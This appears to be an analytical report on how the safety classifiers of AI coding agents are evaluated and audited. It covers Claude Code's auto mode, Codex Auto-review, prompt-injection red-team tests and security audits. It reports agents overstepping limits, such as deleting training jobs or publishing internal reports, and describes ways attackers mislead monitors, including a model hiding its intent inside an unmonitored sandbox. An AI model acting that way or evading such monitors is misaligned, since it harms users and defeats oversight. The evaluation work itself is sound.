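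Anthropic has since added rules that address some of the stress test's scenarios. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the product's documentation as of September 2026, versions from 2.1.195 block changes on a shared cluster that affect more than the resource the user named. From version 2.1.200, the classifier also stops the assistant from deleting a stored resource that it didn't create in the session and the user didn't name. The classifier now receives some information it previously lacked, including the state of a Git repository before a command that could discard unsaved work.

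Local file operations in the working folder are still allowed by default. If the assistant behaved as it did in April and the new rules made the classifier perfect, the miss rate on the same actions would still be 51 in 142, or 36%. Ji and colleagues have published their code, so Anthropic or anyone else could run the 128 prompts on a current version. Running them again with the records outside the project folder would show how much the result depended on where the simulation kept its files.

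### Flagged sessions from real use

In August, Anthropic added a comparison of manual approval and auto mode in customers' sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions were ones that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, from customers who had agreed to let the company use their data for training and analysis. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A harm grade of 7 meant damage to a production system, such as deleting rows from a live database.

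Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of grade 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic reports that the gap held at every severity level it tested. This measure is closer to what customers care about than a miss rate, because it covers harm in real work, including harm from actions that skipped the classifier. However, the comparison is weak evidence that auto mode caused the difference.

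Users chose their own mode at the time, since auto mode didn't become the default until 14 August. Those who chose auto mode may have had different projects, skills or habits from those who chose manual approval. Anthropic's advice could also have affected the comparison. In March, the company warned that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. If users followed that advice, they would have used manual approval more often when working on production systems, where an assistant can cause production-level harm.

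Many users with manual approval had also saved broad allow rules of the kind that auto mode suspends, so the two modes differed in more than who approved the actions. Anthropic doesn't explain how it classified manual sessions in which such rules applied. Part of auto mode's advantage could therefore come from suspending these rules, which a product could do without a classifier.

Studying only flagged sessions can also make the comparison between modes misleading. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flag 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode. At the reported rates, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would contain serious unrequested harm. Auto mode would then have a lower rate of harm among flagged sessions but a slightly higher rate overall. This reversal happens whenever the systems flag auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as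 manual ones. Anthropic publishes neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions, so readers can't rule it out or calculate a confidence interval.

The model's grades introduce further uncertainty. Anthropic doesn't report how often people agreed with them, or whether the grader could tell which mode a session had used. It is also difficult to judge how explicitly a user asked for something. For example, if the user approved a harmful command they hadn't asked for, the grader has to decide whether the approval counts as a request. This happens mainly in manual sessions, so a debatable rule could affect the two modes differently even if it is applied consistently.

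Random assignment would address most of these objections. When Anthropic changed the default, it could have switched a random half of accounts a month before the rest, then compared all sessions from the two groups, including those whose users changed the mode back. Reviewing a random sample of each group's sessions, not just the flagged ones, would show how the new default affected serious harm. Anthropic doesn't describe the August change as such an experiment, but a maker could run one for the next major change to the classifier.

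### OpenAI's evaluation of Codex

OpenAI has published a similar evaluation of Auto-review, a feature of Codex that also replaces human approval with a model. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Codex runs most actions inside a sandbox without review. A separate reviewer, which used GPT-5.4 Thinking at the time, decides whether an action may run outside the sandbox.

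In an illustration based on internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied 7. Trębacz and colleagues report approval rates of 99.1% for actions that reached the reviewer and 99.93% for all actions. The seven denials look more than ten times rarer as a share of all actions. Neither figure gives a true false-alarm rate, because the researchers compared the reviewer's decisions with actions that users had approved, and users can approve dangerous actions.

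OpenAI measured misses on cases that it had at least partly generated, because its traffic contained too few dangerous actions. The reviewer failed to deny 9.7% of overeager actions and 0.7% of prompt injections. The second figure covers only attacks that run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. According to a footnote, the miss rate rises to 9.8% when the test also includes destructive deletion and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses weren't serious, and that their researchers often agreed with the reviewer. They may be right, but removing cases after disagreeing with their labels can make any classifier look better.

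The reviewer scored 96.1% on a third test, which counted a sequence of actions as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it. This is easier than catching a particular dangerous action, since the rejected action could be harmless or come after the damage. The account doesn't give the number of cases in any of the safety tests, so the precision of the scores is unknown.

OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of overeager actions and Anthropic's classifier missed 17%, but these results don't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better, because its cases were synthetic and Anthropic's were real. Anthropic's classifier also missed a smaller share of data leaks in synthetic cases than of overeager actions in real ones, and it missed 11% of the blatant commands in the August experiment with testers. A fair comparison would test both on the same cases.

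Claude Code and Codex both leave some actions unreviewed, but Codex places a technical limit on most of them. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* confirms that commands the sandbox permits run without review. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Neither product would necessarily stop a harmful edit inside the project folder, so Ji and colleagues' scenarios with editable records could expose the same gap in Codex.

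Trębacz and colleagues report that human and automated attackers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and they do not expect this kind of system to give firm guarantees. They also warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless, or act within the sandbox, which the reviewer does not monitor.

### What only the maker can measure

Outsiders can build scenarios, but they can't observe how often dangerous actions arise in other people's private sessions. They had no access to the 10,000 employee calls or the incident log behind Anthropic's tests. A maker can also test designs that it never releases, and so find trade-offs that no test of the finished product could reveal. Anthropic tried a version of the classifier that received only the tool calls, without the user's messages. This version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked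 actions that users had clearly requested.

Incident logs can help others write realistic tests even when the maker can't release the sessions. Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, the assistant tried to end processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. In another, it responded to a failed upload by trying to publish an internal report on a public site. These accounts show what can go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how many dangerous actions the classifier missed, because they cover only successful blocks.

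Anthropic has not published the share of dangerous actions that skip the classifier, which is the most useful figure missing from its evaluations. To estimate it, reviewers who can't see the classifier's decisions would need to examine a random sample of all actions in real sessions, including file edits and actions that ran under allow rules. This review would also find some dangerous actions that nobody noticed at the time. Because dangerous actions are rare, Anthropic should sample more heavily from actions that affect shared systems or sensitive files and adjust for this in the analysis.

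A maker could publish much of this without exposing anyone's code. A table could list, for each dangerous action, a general description, how it was discovered, whether it reached the classifier, the decision at each stage and the product version. Outsiders could then recalculate the miss rate with either denominator and separate the cases that employees refused from those that surfaced later. For Anthropic's 52 cases, the table would fit on two pages and probably explain the 6.6%.

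## Commissioned, commercial and independent audits

Outside auditors don't need the coding assistant to pass, but they may hope for more work from its maker or sell fixes for the flaws they find. How far readers can rely on an audit depends on who pays for it, who chooses the tests, who is allowed to publish the findings and what they release.

When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that auto mode would become Claude Code's default, it reported two outside tests alongside its own data. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes one of them, a pilot in which Apollo tried to get harmful actions past the approval classifier. In the other, Trajectory Labs tested resistance to prompt injection. Security companies also publish audits on their own initiative, as Wiz did with GhostApproval. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* covers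 another, in which DryRun Security examined code written by three assistants. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that advises against using such assistants in cyber defence, ran its own test in July.

| Audit | Who paid | Who chose the tests | Who published | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, approval classifier | Not stated; done with Anthropic | Apollo | Both, but only Anthropic gave miss rates | Summary rates and general lessons |
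| Trajectory Labs, prompt injection | Anthropic | Scenarios kept from Anthropic; who chose the products is not stated | Anthropic | Summary rates and product versions |
| Wiz, GhostApproval | Wiz | Wiz | Wiz | Method, versions, dates, makers' replies |
| DryRun, code written by assistants | DryRun | DryRun | DryRun | Counts and classes of flaw |
| AI Now Institute, self-approving modes | AI Now | AI Now | AI Now | Method and versions |

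### Apollo Research's pilot

Apollo spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and checking whether the classifier blocked them. It then gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, with recommendations. Anthropic changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo tested the new version on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw.

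On the held-out set, Anthropic reports, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Across the shared and held-out attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic had studied before the retest, which could flatter the new version. But the held-out results imply nearly the same improvement. If the old version missed 12% of the held-out attacks, the new one would miss:

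0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88% = 7.8%

This is better evidence than a maker's retest on its own cases because it shows that the changes work on new attacks by the same team. Another team's attacks might differ more.

Neither company reports the number of attacks. With 200 attacks, the change would mean about 12 new catches and 3 or 4 new misses, which is borderline statistically significant. With 1,000, it would mean about 60 new catches and 18 new misses, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

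The false-alarm rate is also missing, so the new version may have caught more attacks only because it blocked more actions. Apollo lists the trade-off between misses and false alarms among its lessons. A monitor can block a risky change when the assistant introduces it or wait until the assistant runs or publishes it, and acting early causes more unnecessary blocks. Neither company says whether a late block counted as a catch.

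Apollo also warns that although a monitor needs context to judge an action, too much information exposes it to prompt injection. Anthropic's remedy gives the classifier more information, so a retest should include attacks hidden in the added information, but neither account mentions any.

Apollo hopes to run further campaigns for AI companies, which gives it a reason to keep Anthropic satisfied. But it is also building a monitoring tool for coding agents, according to Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring*, and gaps in auto mode would help to sell that tool. Because these interests conflict, a reader can't infer from them which way Apollo's judgement might lean.

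### No successes in 720 attempts

Trajectory Labs used 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside a test, such as leaked sensitive data, financial fraud or stolen login details. Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code 2.1.205 with Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and Codex 0.144.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol. It ran each product with its approval classifier on, and again with permission checks off.

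No attack succeeded against a Claude model in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode, 5.83% did, which is 42 of 720.

A result of zero still leaves room for a real risk. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

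If all 720 attempts were independent, the bound would be about 0.4%. If the ten runs of each scenario always had the same outcome, the test would contain only 72 independent results, and the bound would be about 4%. The true figure is probably in between. For example, with a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same scenario, the 720 attempts would be equivalent to about 131 independent ones, and the bound would be 2.3%. Testing three Claude models doesn't lower the 4% bound, because all three faced the same 72 scenarios.

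The zero also provides almost no evidence about the classifier. With permission checks off, attacks on the Claude models succeeded in 0.09% of attempts on average, which matches 2 successes in 2,160 if each model faced all 720 attacks. Auto mode therefore had about two successful attacks to prevent. OpenAI's auto-review had far more to prevent, because attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 137 times (19.03%) with permission checks off. Auto-review cut that number by 69%. Anthropic presents its result as evidence that auto mode reduces the risk of prompt injection, but the numbers better support its own advice to treat the result as a measurement of the underlying model.

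Anthropic doesn't report how Codex's 42 failures were distributed across scenarios, so it is unclear how convincing the comparison with Codex is. The failures could have come from as few as five scenarios. Claude would then have done better on five scenarios and worse on none, and a split that lopsided would arise by chance one time in 16 if the two products were equally resistant. If the failures were spread over 20 scenarios, chance could not plausibly explain the difference.

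Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that is not among those reported, whereas a real attacker would tune them on the current version. Using the older model could have made the test harder for Claude, since attacks may transfer more easily to a model's successors than to a rival's model. It could also have made the test easier, if Anthropic had trained the newer models to resist what worked on the older one. The reported results cover only three Claude models and exclude the one on which the attacks had been made to work, so Anthropic's statement that no attack succeeded against "any of our models" is broader than the test.

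Both products used the same browser add-on, built by Trajectory Labs. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but the audit did not test the protections in the makers' own browser extensions. OpenAI's models did worse on tasks that required a browser than on tasks where tools returned text, so the 5.83% rate depends on the mix of tasks. A developer who never lets the assistant use a browser needs the rate for text tasks alone.

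The OpenAI figure was out of date when Anthropic published it on 7 August. The tests used the latest product versions available on 17 July, and Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before publication. Anthropic was right to disclose this, but it could have had the 720 attempts rerun before publishing a comparison with a competitor.

Anthropic reports results for Opus 5 on Claude Code 2.1.205, but *Permission Denied* found that a later version, 2.1.206, could not run that model. Anthropic doesn't explain the discrepancy. Trajectory Labs may have had early access or a special build.

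### Companies that sell a remedy

Wiz ends its GhostApproval report by describing Wiz Sensor, a product that raises an alert when a project with a dangerous link arrives on a machine or when a program changes a sensitive file. A company that sells such a product has a reason to study flaws the product detects and to rate them as severe.

Wiz also belongs to Google, which makes Antigravity, one of the products Wiz tested. *Google Completes $32 Billion Acquisition of Wiz* (2026), a notice from Cleary Gottlieb, a law firm that advised Google, dates the completion to 11 March 2026, and CRN's *Google Closes $32B Wiz Acquisition* confirms the deal. Wiz had reported the flaw in Antigravity to Google two weeks before the deal closed. When it published the audit in July, Wiz had been part of Google for almost four months, and its report doesn't mention the ownership.

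There is little sign that Wiz favoured its owner, Google. It rated the flaw in Google's Antigravity critical and the one in Amazon Q high, which is a lower rating. It praised Google, AWS and Cursor alike for prompt fixes, and Google's fix took about as long as AWS's (85 days and 83). Leaving out the ownership is still a fault, because readers who don't know about it have no reason to check for bias.

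Readers also need to check the denominator of sellers' headline figures. *36% of Successful AI Coding Agent Attacks End in Remote Code Execution* (2026) is a press release from Straiker, a company that sells protection for AI agents. The 36% is a share of the attacks that succeeded. If one attempt in ten succeeded, 3.6% of attempts would have ended with the attacker's code running on the machine.

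DryRun's study has a more basic problem, because DryRun used its own commercial product to find the vulnerabilities. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each built a web app for tracking children's allergies and a browser game. They worked from ordinary product specifications with no security advice and submitted the code in 30 pull requests (batches of proposed changes). DryRun's review software flagged at least one vulnerability in 26 of the 30 (87%). The study measures the security of the code that assistants write, not whether they respect permissions.

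The software reported 143 issues over 38 scans, but that total is a poor measure of the finished applications. The six final scans found 53 issues. The web app already had nine before any assistant worked on it, so as many as 27 of the 53 could be inherited, and the net increase was 26. Help Net Security doesn't specify whether an issue that persisted through several scans was counted each time. Codex's web app ended with one issue fewer than the starting code. Codex may have fixed an issue, or the scanner may have missed it the second time. Scanning the same code several times would show how much the counts vary when nothing has changed.

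DryRun says its scanner found 88% of the vulnerabilities planted in its own earlier benchmark. According to Veracode (2026), which markets its products together with DryRun's, that was 23 of 26, so the 95% confidence interval is about 71% to 96%. More importantly, the 87% headline depends on how many of the flagged issues are real, which a detection rate doesn't measure. *Comparative Analysis of AI-Augmented vs. Rule-Based SAST in Identifying Vulnerabilities*, a Tampere University study, found through manual checks that 73.4% of one commercial scanner's findings and 77.9% of another's were false.

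If three-quarters of DryRun's findings were also false, and each of the 26 flagged pull requests had four findings, each pull request would have a 68% chance of containing at least one real flaw. About 18 of the 26 would then be expected to contain one. DryRun's software analyses code differently from many scanners and may be far more accurate, but that would need separate evidence.

Two security reviewers who don't know which assistant wrote the code could validate the scanner by checking every finding and trying to exploit the ones they confirm. They would also need to examine the four pull requests that the scanner passed. For a human baseline, developers would have to build the same features from the same specifications and have their code scanned in the same way. If the scanner flagged 25 of their 30 pull requests, the study would be evidence about software development in general, not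 about AI assistants.

Auditors can also test code by trying to exploit it. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had the two assistants build the same web app in 12 sessions, three per assistant for each of two starting projects, then ran 33 fixed exploit tests on the finished code. Such tests miss any flaw that nobody wrote a test for, but a successful exploit shows a real weakness without relying on a scanner. The scores mostly reflected the framework, the ready-made foundation for the app, rather than the assistant.

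That result is another reason to distrust a ranking based on one build per assistant and application. DigiconAsia reports that Claude left the most unresolved high-severity issues in DryRun's study, while Help Net Security reports that Gemini had the most in the game. Both reports can be true because the ranking may differ between applications.

### A working attack and a zero rate

The AI Now Institute got both Claude Code and Codex to run untrusted code in modes where the tools approve their own actions. This doesn't contradict Trajectory Labs' finding that no attack in a fixed set worked, because AI Now needed only one attack that did.

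If ten of 1,000 possible attacks always work and the rest always fail, a random selection of 72 would miss all ten nearly half the time. The measured success rate would then be zero, even though an adaptive attacker needs to find only one of the ten.

The two studies also tested different versions of the tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* lists Claude Code versions up to 2.1.199 and Codex 0.142.4, both slightly older than those Trajectory Labs tested. But both studies included Claude Sonnet 5, so newer models can't be the whole explanation.

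*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported on 27 August that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had an attack on Opus 5, a newer model, in auto mode that, by his account, worked 80% of the time. This figure is the success rate of one attack designed for one product, whereas the earlier zero is an average over 72 attacks designed for an older model. Rehberger's result is therefore more relevant to whether a determined attacker could get through. However, the 80% is his own figure, and calculating a confidence interval would require the number of attempts.

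AI Now sells no remedy, but it does take a policy position, arguing that the weakness can't be fixed in the model and that governments should reconsider using these tools for national security. Its demonstration shows that particular versions were vulnerable, but the wider conclusion depends on a separate argument that language models can't reliably distinguish instructions from data. Eljan Mahammadli of the company Polygraf AI told Infosecurity Magazine that he accepts this argument but not the conclusion about cyber defence. He blames a setup in which one process reads untrusted material, runs commands and can reach sensitive systems, with only a classifier as protection. His narrower claim fits the evidence better, because AI Now tested that kind of setup and not one that separates those functions.

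### Conditions for trusting an interested auditor

Readers need little trust in an auditor who reports a flaw if others can reproduce it. For example, others can check Wiz's finding about where Claude Code writes a file, regardless of who owns Wiz. Trust matters much more for a rate, a ranking or a clean result, because each depends on choices that the reader can't see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for outside audits of AI developers, including several that address those choices. Two of the paper's many contributors work at Apollo.

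The auditor should fix the scenarios, the success rule and the number of runs before testing. Otherwise someone who has seen the results can choose the measure that makes them look best. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define the measures instead of checking ones the company has selected. Anthropic mentions no protocol fixed in advance for either commissioned test, and doesn't report who or what decided whether an attack by Trajectory Labs had succeeded. A language model often does the scoring in automated evaluations, according to *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), in which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources introduces guidance from an international network of government AI institutes. If a language model scored the Trajectory Labs attacks, readers would need its error rate.

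Both commissioned tests used held-out cases, and this is their greatest strength. DryRun's study did not need them in the same way, since no maker was preparing for it. Keeping cases secret is hard because the models run on their makers' servers, and a maker could in principle find the attacks in its logs. Brundage and colleagues recommend test environments in which the audited company can't observe the tests. A public body can also hold the cases. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the US standards agency NIST has started a programme of independent evaluations on blind test data.

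Audits need to identify the exact versions tested because findings go out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that a finding should lapse automatically when its assumptions no longer hold, a rule that the new release of Auto-review would have triggered. Apollo favours repeating its campaigns when a new monitor version is released, but neither it nor Anthropic identifies the two classifier versions behind the 12% and the 7%. Wiz and AI Now name the product versions they tested, while Help Net Security gives only the models for DryRun's study.

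A sponsor should also commit to reporting every test and every product, whatever the result. Suppose attacks succeed in 2% of all scenarios. A test of 72 scenarios would still have a 23% chance of recording no successful attacks. A maker that commissioned five such tests, each with new scenarios, and published only the best would have a 74% chance of being able to report no successful attacks. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, but readers can't check because there is no register of commissioned tests. Security companies' reports are more likely to omit a product that passed than one that failed.

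Released traces let outsiders recount the results, but they can also give attackers material they can use. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends maximum transparency by default, with enough detail for readers to judge an evaluation's limits and, where feasible, repeat it. The UK AI Security Institute, summarising that proposal, notes that it still allows evaluators to withhold sensitive material such as cyber datasets. Trajectory Labs could satisfy both aims by releasing a file with one line per run, giving the scenario number, model, permission mode and outcome. The file would have 5,760 lines, 720 for each of eight configurations. It would show how many scenarios produced Codex's 42 failures without revealing any attack text.

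The auditor must also be free to publish without the client's approval. Brundage and colleagues say that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, usually under contracts that outsiders never see. They would let a company correct factual errors but not shape the conclusions. Wiz did something similar when it printed Anthropic's correction about version 2.1.32 beside its own account. Apollo published its lessons almost four weeks before Anthropic's announcement but included no miss rates. Apollo may have chosen to leave them out or had no right to release them. Readers could tell which if the relevant contract clause were published.

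None of this removes the dependence on the client's money. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, supports outside assessments "when implemented in appropriate contexts", which leaves open who decides what is appropriate. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that even a limited audit lasting a few weeks to a few months would cost $300,000 to $600,000. Few independent researchers could afford that, so developers will probably keep paying for much of this work. Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to disclose financial relationships, and their higher levels of assurance require someone other than the audited company to pay. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, starting with contributions from the Frontier Model Forum's founding members. Such a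 fund would help most if it also appointed the auditors, because a company that chooses its own can still avoid those who find the most problems.
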